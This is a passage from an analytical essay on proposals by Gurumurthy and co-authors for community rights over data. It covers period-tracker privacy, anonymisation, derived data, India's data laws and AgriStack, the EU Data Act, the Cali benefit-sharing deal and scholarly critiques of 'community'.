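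DECODE was a fixed-term experiment whose EU funding ended in 2019, two years before the working paper came out. DECODE's *Reclaiming personal data for the common good* describes pilots with two cooperative platforms, along with hackathons, prizes and meetups. Gurumurthy's 2025 text credits the project with open standards for public data and privacy-preserving apps for digital democracy. These products are useful, but they fall far short of reordering the data economy. Stefaan Verhulst, a data governance researcher at New York University, had told the roundtable that most of the data trusts he had seen were not financially viable in the long run.

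The Barcelona example also supports a narrower claim than Gurumurthy and Chami's. The city could demand data from its suppliers because it was their customer, but it had no such power over a company that sells sensors directly to households. And where residents chose whether to contribute, the scheme was itself a form of voluntary stewardship.

### Period trackers and the limits of opting out

*Beyond data bodies* (Gurumurthy and Chami, 2022), the next working paper in the series, arrives at the same proposal from feminist theory. It examines the market for period-tracking apps, which record a user's menstrual cycle, health and sex life to make predictions about her body. Privacy International, a campaign group, found that the Indian app Maya started sending data to Facebook before users had agreed to Maya's privacy policy.

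Many feminist writers respond that data about a body deserves the same protection as the body itself. Anja Kovacs is a leading proponent of this view in India. In *Informed consent*, Kovacs and Jain object to treating data as a resource that is simply "out there", ready for mining. They point out that people describe the non-consensual sharing of their sexual images as assault, not as a breach of data protection. During the pandemic, the Indian state of Karnataka told people in home quarantine to send hourly selfies with their location. Few would have accepted an official at the door every hour, but Kovacs and Jain think the digital version seemed tolerable because people imagined data as separate from the body.

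Their view, unlike a theory of fair shares, can explain why Maya's secret transfer to Facebook would still have been wrong if Maya had paid its users a good price or given the profits to a women's clinic.

Gurumurthy and Chami accept this as a starting point, but argue that personal control over data is not enough. Like a driver who refuses to sell her trip data, a woman who avoids tracking apps is still exposed to the patterns that companies learn from other people's data. In *A Relational Theory of Data Governance*, Viljoen (2021) attributes this to how data production puts people into relations with a whole population.

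Suppose an app's developer finds from a million users' data that a certain change in sleep and shopping habits often means a pregnancy. A company with a non-user's sleep and shopping records could then guess that she is pregnant. Without records about her it could not make that guess, but an insurer might still raise premiums for all women of her age in her district. Opting out therefore gives some protection against individual prediction and almost none against decisions about groups. Gurumurthy and Chami do not separate these two effects, and their claim that opting out "cannot restore our sovereignty" is too sweeping when applied to individual prediction.

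The Maya case fits Kovacs's remedy better than theirs. Storing the data only on the user's phone, or enforcing a proper consent rule, would have stopped the transfer. Kovacs and Jain also see consent as more than a private choice. They draw on the political theorist Carole Pateman to argue that unequal power can make consent meaningless, and they want structural changes to data collection and use. The two pairs of authors disagree mainly about whether data may count as a resource at all.

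Gurumurthy and Chami want "collective controls" over health data, not just individual control. Trusts could manage records from public hospitals, and health cooperatives could run their own period trackers. Each person would keep the right to decide how much to share. Gurumurthy and Chami warn that such bodies need safeguards against elites and "local patriarchies". The warning is apt, because a woman whose in-laws sit on a cooperative's board may be at greater risk from them than from a foreign advertiser.

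### Anonymity, collection and the largest firms

The proposal relies on irreversible anonymisation, which is hard to achieve for the data firms most want. A minute-by-minute record of a home's energy use still shows when the residents wake, leave and go to sleep, even with no name on it. Anyone who knows that one resident of the street works nights could pick out her record. Adding up the readings of fifty homes hides her, and the total is good enough for planning a local grid, but a start-up couldn't use it to detect failing refrigerators.

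Gurumurthy and Chami recognise that profiling can happen even when anonymisation works, and they call for safeguards against it. They would also require data businesses to disclose their sources to an authority. By 2025 Gurumurthy had gone further and argued that the law should regulate data by its use rather than its type, because analysis of innocuous data can lead to sensitive conclusions. This is sensible, but it weakens the case for the semi-commons proposal, which grants access partly according to whether data is personal.

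Critics of compulsory sharing usually worry that companies will collect less data. This seems unlikely for a ride-hailing platform, which needs trip records to run its service and could still profit from them. The risk is real for a company that installs expensive sensors mainly to sell the readings, because rivals could wait and ask for a copy, though much would depend on the price of access.

The opposite danger is that companies would go on collecting as much data as they can, which Nair, Bedi and Sinha saw as a danger in the Indian committee's scheme. Under the semi-commons, cities and rival companies would also come to depend on the flow of data. Purtova and van Maanen (2024), in *Data as an economic good, data as a commons, and data governance*, review the economics literature and conclude that treating data as an economic good can only lead to more data production. *Beyond data bodies*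 describes the conflict as a balance between "data minimalism" for the sake of autonomy and "data maximalism" for the public interest, but gives no rule for striking it.

Letting every private firm apply for access could also help the largest firms most, because they already hold the most data. A start-up and a giant could both use the same energy readings, but the giant can combine them with search histories and maps, and it has far more computing power.

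Gurumurthy and Chami have two defences: the law could set stricter conditions for some applicants than for others, and a government could bar the largest platforms from applying. They also propose a structural separation between the businesses of holding data, providing cloud computing, building digital intelligence and selling services to consumers. This would address the problem directly, but breaking up some of the world's most valuable companies is much harder than passing a law on access. Without that separation, a semi-commons may mostly redistribute data among firms.

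### The unsettled question of derived data

The entitlements cover the base layer. Like the Indian committee's scheme, they leave out digital intelligence, where most of the value lies. In the energy example, the rival would get the readings, while the manufacturer would keep the model that predicts when people are at home and what they will pay for heating.

Gurumurthy and Chami admit this gap in their June 2021 summary, where they write that derived data and intelligence need further conceptual and legal work, within a "whole-of-economy approach" and an international framework. It is hard to say how much of a model's value came from one street's data, because the model may combine energy readings with shopping and traffic records from several countries, and it also reflects the work of the engineers who built it.

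In her 2025 restatement, Gurumurthy gives a partial answer that favours the data holder. The holder may derive new data and keep the profits, within legal limits for market fairness that she does not specify. The ban on profiling would restrict the holder further, perhaps severely, because a forecast of one household's habits is hard to distinguish from a profile. She also cites a proposal by Seliem El-Sayed and colleagues to tax data uses that bring private gain but little public value. A tax would remove the need to trace each community's contribution, but the money would go to the state, and the community would gain no additional say over the model.

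## Reception in law, policy and scholarship, 2022 to 2026

Gurumurthy and her co-authors made their proposals hoping to influence laws that India and the European Union were still drafting. India then dropped compulsory data sharing, and the EU gave new data access rights to device users and businesses, but not to communities.

### India turns to government data

India's 2019 personal data bill would have let the central government order any company to hand over non-personal data for planning and public services. In December 2021 a parliamentary committee recommended a single law for both personal and non-personal data. The government withdrew the bill in August 2022, and its replacement, the Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023, covers only personal data. The Act does not provide for a Non-Personal Data Authority, trustees or a community right. It also omits data portability, which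 the 2019 bill had included.

The expert committee had wanted companies to share non-personal data for the public's benefit. The draft National Data Governance Framework Policy of May 2022 kept the aim of opening up such data, but it made sharing voluntary for private companies and had government departments provide anonymised data to researchers and start-ups. The policy would therefore mostly give companies the public's data. Singh's seat on the committee is still the clearest case of the argument reaching a government.

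### "Material resources of the community"

The 2021 draft also relied on Article 39(b) of India's constitution, which directs the state to distribute "the ownership and control of the material resources of the community" to serve the common good. Singh and Gurumurthy used an earlier, broad reading of this phrase, which included private resources as well as public ones.

On 5 November 2024 a nine-judge bench of the Supreme Court narrowed that reading in *Property Owners Association v. State of Maharashtra*. The majority held that private property can be a material resource of the community, but not all of it is. Whether a particular property qualifies depends on its nature, its effect on the community's well-being, its scarcity, and what happens if private parties concentrate it in their hands.

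The case was about run-down buildings in Mumbai, so applying these tests to data requires inference. Concentration counts in favour of a community claim to a platform's trip records. Scarcity probably counts against it, since one person's use of data leaves no less for others, although a company that withholds the only copy makes the data scarce in practice. The majority also thought that the public trust doctrine, which Singh and Gurumurthy preferred to outright acquisition, could help identify community resources.

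The ruling therefore leaves room for their argument, but a government would have to argue it separately for each kind of data. Even under the broad reading, a community could not have sued for its data, because article 39(b) is a guide for lawmakers that courts cannot enforce directly.

### The EU's Data Act

The EU came closer to the semi-commons. Its Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, covers connected products such as cars and thermostats. A household with energy sensors can demand its readings for free and have the manufacturer pass them to a rival firm, which may have to pay. The manufacturer needs a contract with the household before it can use the non-personal readings. This gives the household more control than Gurumurthy and Chami would have given it, though most people will presumably agree to the contract when they set up the device. The Act also bars the largest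 platforms from receiving data in this way, a safeguard Gurumurthy and Chami had also considered.

Other parts of the Act are much narrower than their proposal. A rival cannot apply for the readings unless a household asks. A city can demand data only in cases of exceptional need, such as a flood, or when it needs the data for a specific public task and cannot get it any other way. The manufacturer keeps whatever it infers from the readings. Because each right belongs to the user of a particular device, fifty households have fifty separate claims and no joint claim to the pooled data.

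In *Designing an effective data-sharing framework for AgriStack*, Gurumurthy, Chami and Lakra (2025) point out that this gives a farmer rights in the data a connected harvester collects about her soil if she owns or leases the machine, but not if she pays a contractor to harvest the same field.

The Uber drivers discussed in the 2021 draft gained some rights over data, mostly through labour law. The final Digital Markets Act kept the right of access for businesses on a platform, but it binds only companies that the European Commission designates as gatekeepers, and Uber was not among those named in September 2023. A separate directive on platform work, which member states had to put into national law by 2 December 2026, lets drivers take their ratings to a competitor. It also lets workers' representatives find out how automated systems monitor drivers and make decisions about them. This comes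 nearest to a collective right, but it does not give drivers a copy of the pooled trip records.

### Paying for genetic sequences

The dispute over genetic sequences went better for Singh and Gurumurthy. At a UN biodiversity conference in Cali, Colombia, in November 2024, governments agreed that larger companies profiting from sequence data should pay into a common fund. The suggested rate is 1 per cent of profits or 0.1 per cent of revenue, and at least half the money should go to Indigenous Peoples and local communities. Payment is voluntary unless a country makes it compulsory, and the United States is not a party to the underlying treaty.

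The agreement supports the principle that those who profit from data about a community's resources owe something in return, but not the community's right to decide whether the data is used, since a company can use the sequences without asking anyone. The company pays according to its size and sector, so it does not have to work out which sequence contributed to which drug.

That design could help with the problem of derived data, which Gurumurthy and Chami had left unresolved. Like the tax Gurumurthy cited in 2025, a charge on companies that build models would not require tracing each community's contribution, but a government could reserve part of the money for communities. Dividing that money would be difficult. Indigenous Peoples and local communities already have some standing in biodiversity law, but the residents of a street have no equivalent in data law.

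### Farmers as "data originators"

AgriStack is the Indian government's project to link databases on farmers, land and crops and open them to public and private users. It resembles the pool of farm data that Gurumurthy described in the oil interview. She, Chami and Lakra tried to write detailed rules for such a pool in their brief.

Gurumurthy and colleagues want the law to recognise farmers as "data originators", a term they chose because it covers non-personal data such as soil moisture. A farmer could see the data about her land, take it to another provider and limit how others use it, and no contract could remove these rights. Companies that took data from AgriStack would have to return improved datasets to the pool. Otherwise, they warn, public data could subsidise businesses that do little for farmers.

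A new Agriculture Data Access Board would issue permits lasting up to five years. It would first check each proposal for discriminatory profiling, possibly with help from farmers' organisations. The check matters because the 2023 Act exempts personal data that is already public, including many land records. A lender could use these records to target small farmers with loans on very bad terms. The brief would require companies to explain their AI models' results and state how they prevent such profiling.

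The brief goes further than the semi-commons proposal on derived data. A farmer who changed provider could take "essential inferences" with her, so she would not have to start again with a service that had no information about her fields. The brief also recommends that the government consider requiring companies to share inferences with the state for purposes such as responding to crop failure.

But the community's right is weaker than in 2021, when the community was supposed to have the deciding say. Access and portability rights now belong to individual farmers or farms. When a company uses pooled data for research or new products, the public has a right to be informed and consulted, modelled on the Aarhus Convention, a treaty on environmental decisions. The brief is also inconsistent about consent. It first promises farmers informed and free consent before anyone reuses public records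 about them, then concedes that consent may be hard to manage for pooled data.

Gurumurthy and colleagues would attach rights in non-personal data to the "farm unit", so that the rights continue when the farmer changes, but they do not say whether the landlord or the tenant would hold them. Many Indian farmers work land they do not own, often without a written lease, so a rule that followed the land records could give them to the wrong person.

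Sceptics of state-led sharing would also worry about the board, because the state would supply most of the initial data, set up the regulator and perhaps gain access to companies' inferences. The 2023 Act also lets the central government exempt its own agencies from privacy duties. The brief's safeguard is that every use must have a basis in statute and be proportionate, as the Supreme Court's 2017 privacy judgment requires. This is firmer than the checks in the 2021 draft, but the board's independence would depend on who appointed its members. The government does not appear to have adopted the proposal.

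### The United Nations and the open data movement

The UN has put benefit sharing on its agenda, though there is little evidence that Gurumurthy caused this. In September 2024 the General Assembly asked for a working group on data governance whose mandate includes sharing the benefits of data. The group has 27 state and 27 non-state members, according to UNCTAD, the UN trade and development body that serves as its secretariat. Gurumurthy addressed benefit sharing in a 2025 text for the group, after the mandate had been set.

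The group had to report to the General Assembly by the session that opened in September 2026. In March of that year it was still discussing the report's structure and content, according to Digital Watch's *Fifth meeting of the UN CSTD multi-stakeholder working group on data governance*. Its members work by "modified consensus", which Digital Watch's *Decoding the UN CSTD Working Group on Data Governance online series* describes as a way to record differing views in the main text without giving anyone a veto. The report could therefore include benefit sharing even if some governments oppose it, but this would not commit those governments to anything.

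Her influence is easier to document at the Open Knowledge Foundation, which has promoted open data for two decades. She and Chami wrote the research framework for *Towards a Sustainable Data Commons Ecosystem*, the foundation's 2026 report with IT for Change, by Ana Méndez de Andés and Semra Sonmez. The report's glossary also takes several definitions from Gurumurthy and Chami. The report draws on 28 interviews about local government data, open science and open graphic design.

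Méndez de Andés and Sonmez argue that openness alone no longer serves many communities, because technology companies take open material to train AI models whatever its licence, and raw datasets mostly help those with the tools and staff to interpret them. They want communities to decide what to share, with whom and for whose benefit, and propose twelve rights. A "right to fuzziness", for instance, would let a community choose how much detail each outsider sees. Others are closer to aspirations, and it is hard to see who would have to honour a "right to spaces for experimentation".

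The report is weak evidence of Gurumurthy's wider reach, because IT for Change published it and she helped review it. The Foundation's change of emphasis is more striking, because it spent years campaigning for open access and now doubts that access is enough. That doubt strengthens the worry that the semi-commons would mostly help the largest firms.

### Thick and thin communities

Scholars have continued to worry about who counts as the community. Fia and van Maanen (2025), in *Through thick and thin*, complain that writers on data commons rely on the word "community" without examining it. They do not discuss Gurumurthy's work, though they mention community rights in data and cite an IT for Change paper by Aditya Singh and Divij Joshi.

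They place communities on the scholar Taylor Dotson's scale from thin to thick. Members of a thick community know each other in several ways, help each other without keeping track of favours, share ideas about how to live, and find it hard to leave. Members of a thin community are bound by contracts and self-interest and can easily leave. Indigenous groups that seek control over their data are usually thick, while companies that pool data under a contract are thin.

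Fia and van Maanen use the term "community-washing" for policies that attribute to a group a solidarity it does not have. Their example is Sidewalk Toronto, a planned smart district whose data scheme treated the city as one community with shared interests. They also warn that a policy based on a community's supposed character can harm minorities within it, and that one community's control over data may reduce another's.

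This is a serious problem for the 2021 draft, which applied precedents from forest communities to ride-hailing drivers and city residents. A forest village can often make decisions together because its members already depend on one another. Drivers who compete for the same passengers may not be able to, even if the law treats them as a community.

The same article contains a partial answer. Elinor Ostrom thought that a government could help people start to govern a resource together and that a sense of community could develop later. A drivers' cooperative might begin as a loose group with one shared grievance and become a closer community through bargaining. This would justify giving the drivers a chance to organise, but it gives less support for assuming that a trustee can speak for them before they have organised.

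### Collective action and individual rights

Dencik (2025), in *'Rescuing' data justice?*, also wants collective responses to data harms. She does not cite Gurumurthy, and her examples are mainly European. She argues that governments and companies have reduced data justice to individual rights, ethics guidelines and technical corrections for bias, none of which changes the business model. Drawing on Marxist and feminist thought, she starts her analysis with the relations between groups and the people who suffer the harm.

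This leads Dencik away from a right to data, and she thinks that neither the problem nor the solution may be about data. She cites research showing that workplaces with works councils or a legal right to joint decision-making, as in Germany and Sweden, cope better with data-driven management. Many unions are now putting more effort into organising and less into data rights alone. For the 1,000 drivers in the invented example, a union that could negotiate pay might help them more than a copy of everyone's trip records. Gurumurthy could reply that the union would bargain better if it knew how the company set pay, and the two approaches are compatible.

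Defenders of individual rights can draw a different lesson from one of Dencik's cases. In 2020 a Dutch court stopped SyRI, a government system that combined people's records to look for welfare fraud, because it infringed human rights. Campaign groups enforced a right that each person holds, and so protected a whole population, without anyone first having to define a community or give it ownership of anything. The case is a strong argument against the claim that individual rights cannot deal with group harms. It does not answer Gurumurthy's economic complaint, because the court stopped a harmful use of data and had no profits to distribute.

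### When taking part is not enough

Nanda and Kaur (2026), two researchers at the Aapti Institute in Bengaluru, independently reach some of Gurumurthy's conclusions. In *Not ‘Just’ Data*, they argue that the law should regulate health data by its use, not its type, since a shopping history can reveal an illness as surely as a medical record. Gurumurthy took the same position in 2025. They do not cite her, and their only link to IT for Change is an essay by other authors that it published.

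Some scholars are more doubtful than Gurumurthy about participation. Powerful institutions can invite people to meetings, keep control of the agenda and then treat attendance as approval. Nanda and Kaur say that no form of participation can repair a system in which people must give up their data to receive urgent care or asylum. In *The politics of data justice*, Akbari objects that advocates have said little about what participation means under authoritarian rule. These criticisms are general, but they apply to the farmers' organisations and health cooperatives in Gurumurthy's proposals. For example, a farmer who needs a subsidy cannot easily refuse to be in the database used to deliver it.

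Nanda and Kaur still think participation can work, and they give examples. In India's Lakshadweep islands, fishing communities helped design the logbooks that record their catch and use the results to manage fishing. At the Native BioData Consortium in the United States, tribal members have set the research agenda from the start, and the biobank is on tribal land. Both examples are encouraging, but they involve people who already had strong ties, so they provide little evidence about whether the residents of a large city could do the same.

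Other critics share Kovacs and Jain's objection to treating data as a resource. Nanda and Kaur report that Māori principles for genomic research treat genetic data as an extension of the body and the community. They also cite the theorists Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias, who compare the idea that data is simply there for companies to take with how empires viewed natural resources.

Gurumurthy came closest to answering the critics in the 2022 paper on period trackers, where she and Chami accepted the link between data and the body but argued that personal control was not enough. In her AgriStack brief, she moves somewhat closer to the critics' position by suggesting limits on uses that could harm farmers, even when the data is non-personal, but she still treats a larger pool of data as a good thing. Māori communities that assert authority over their genomic data claim the power to refuse a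 project entirely, while farmers in AgriStack could object to the reuse of their pooled data but could not necessarily stop it.
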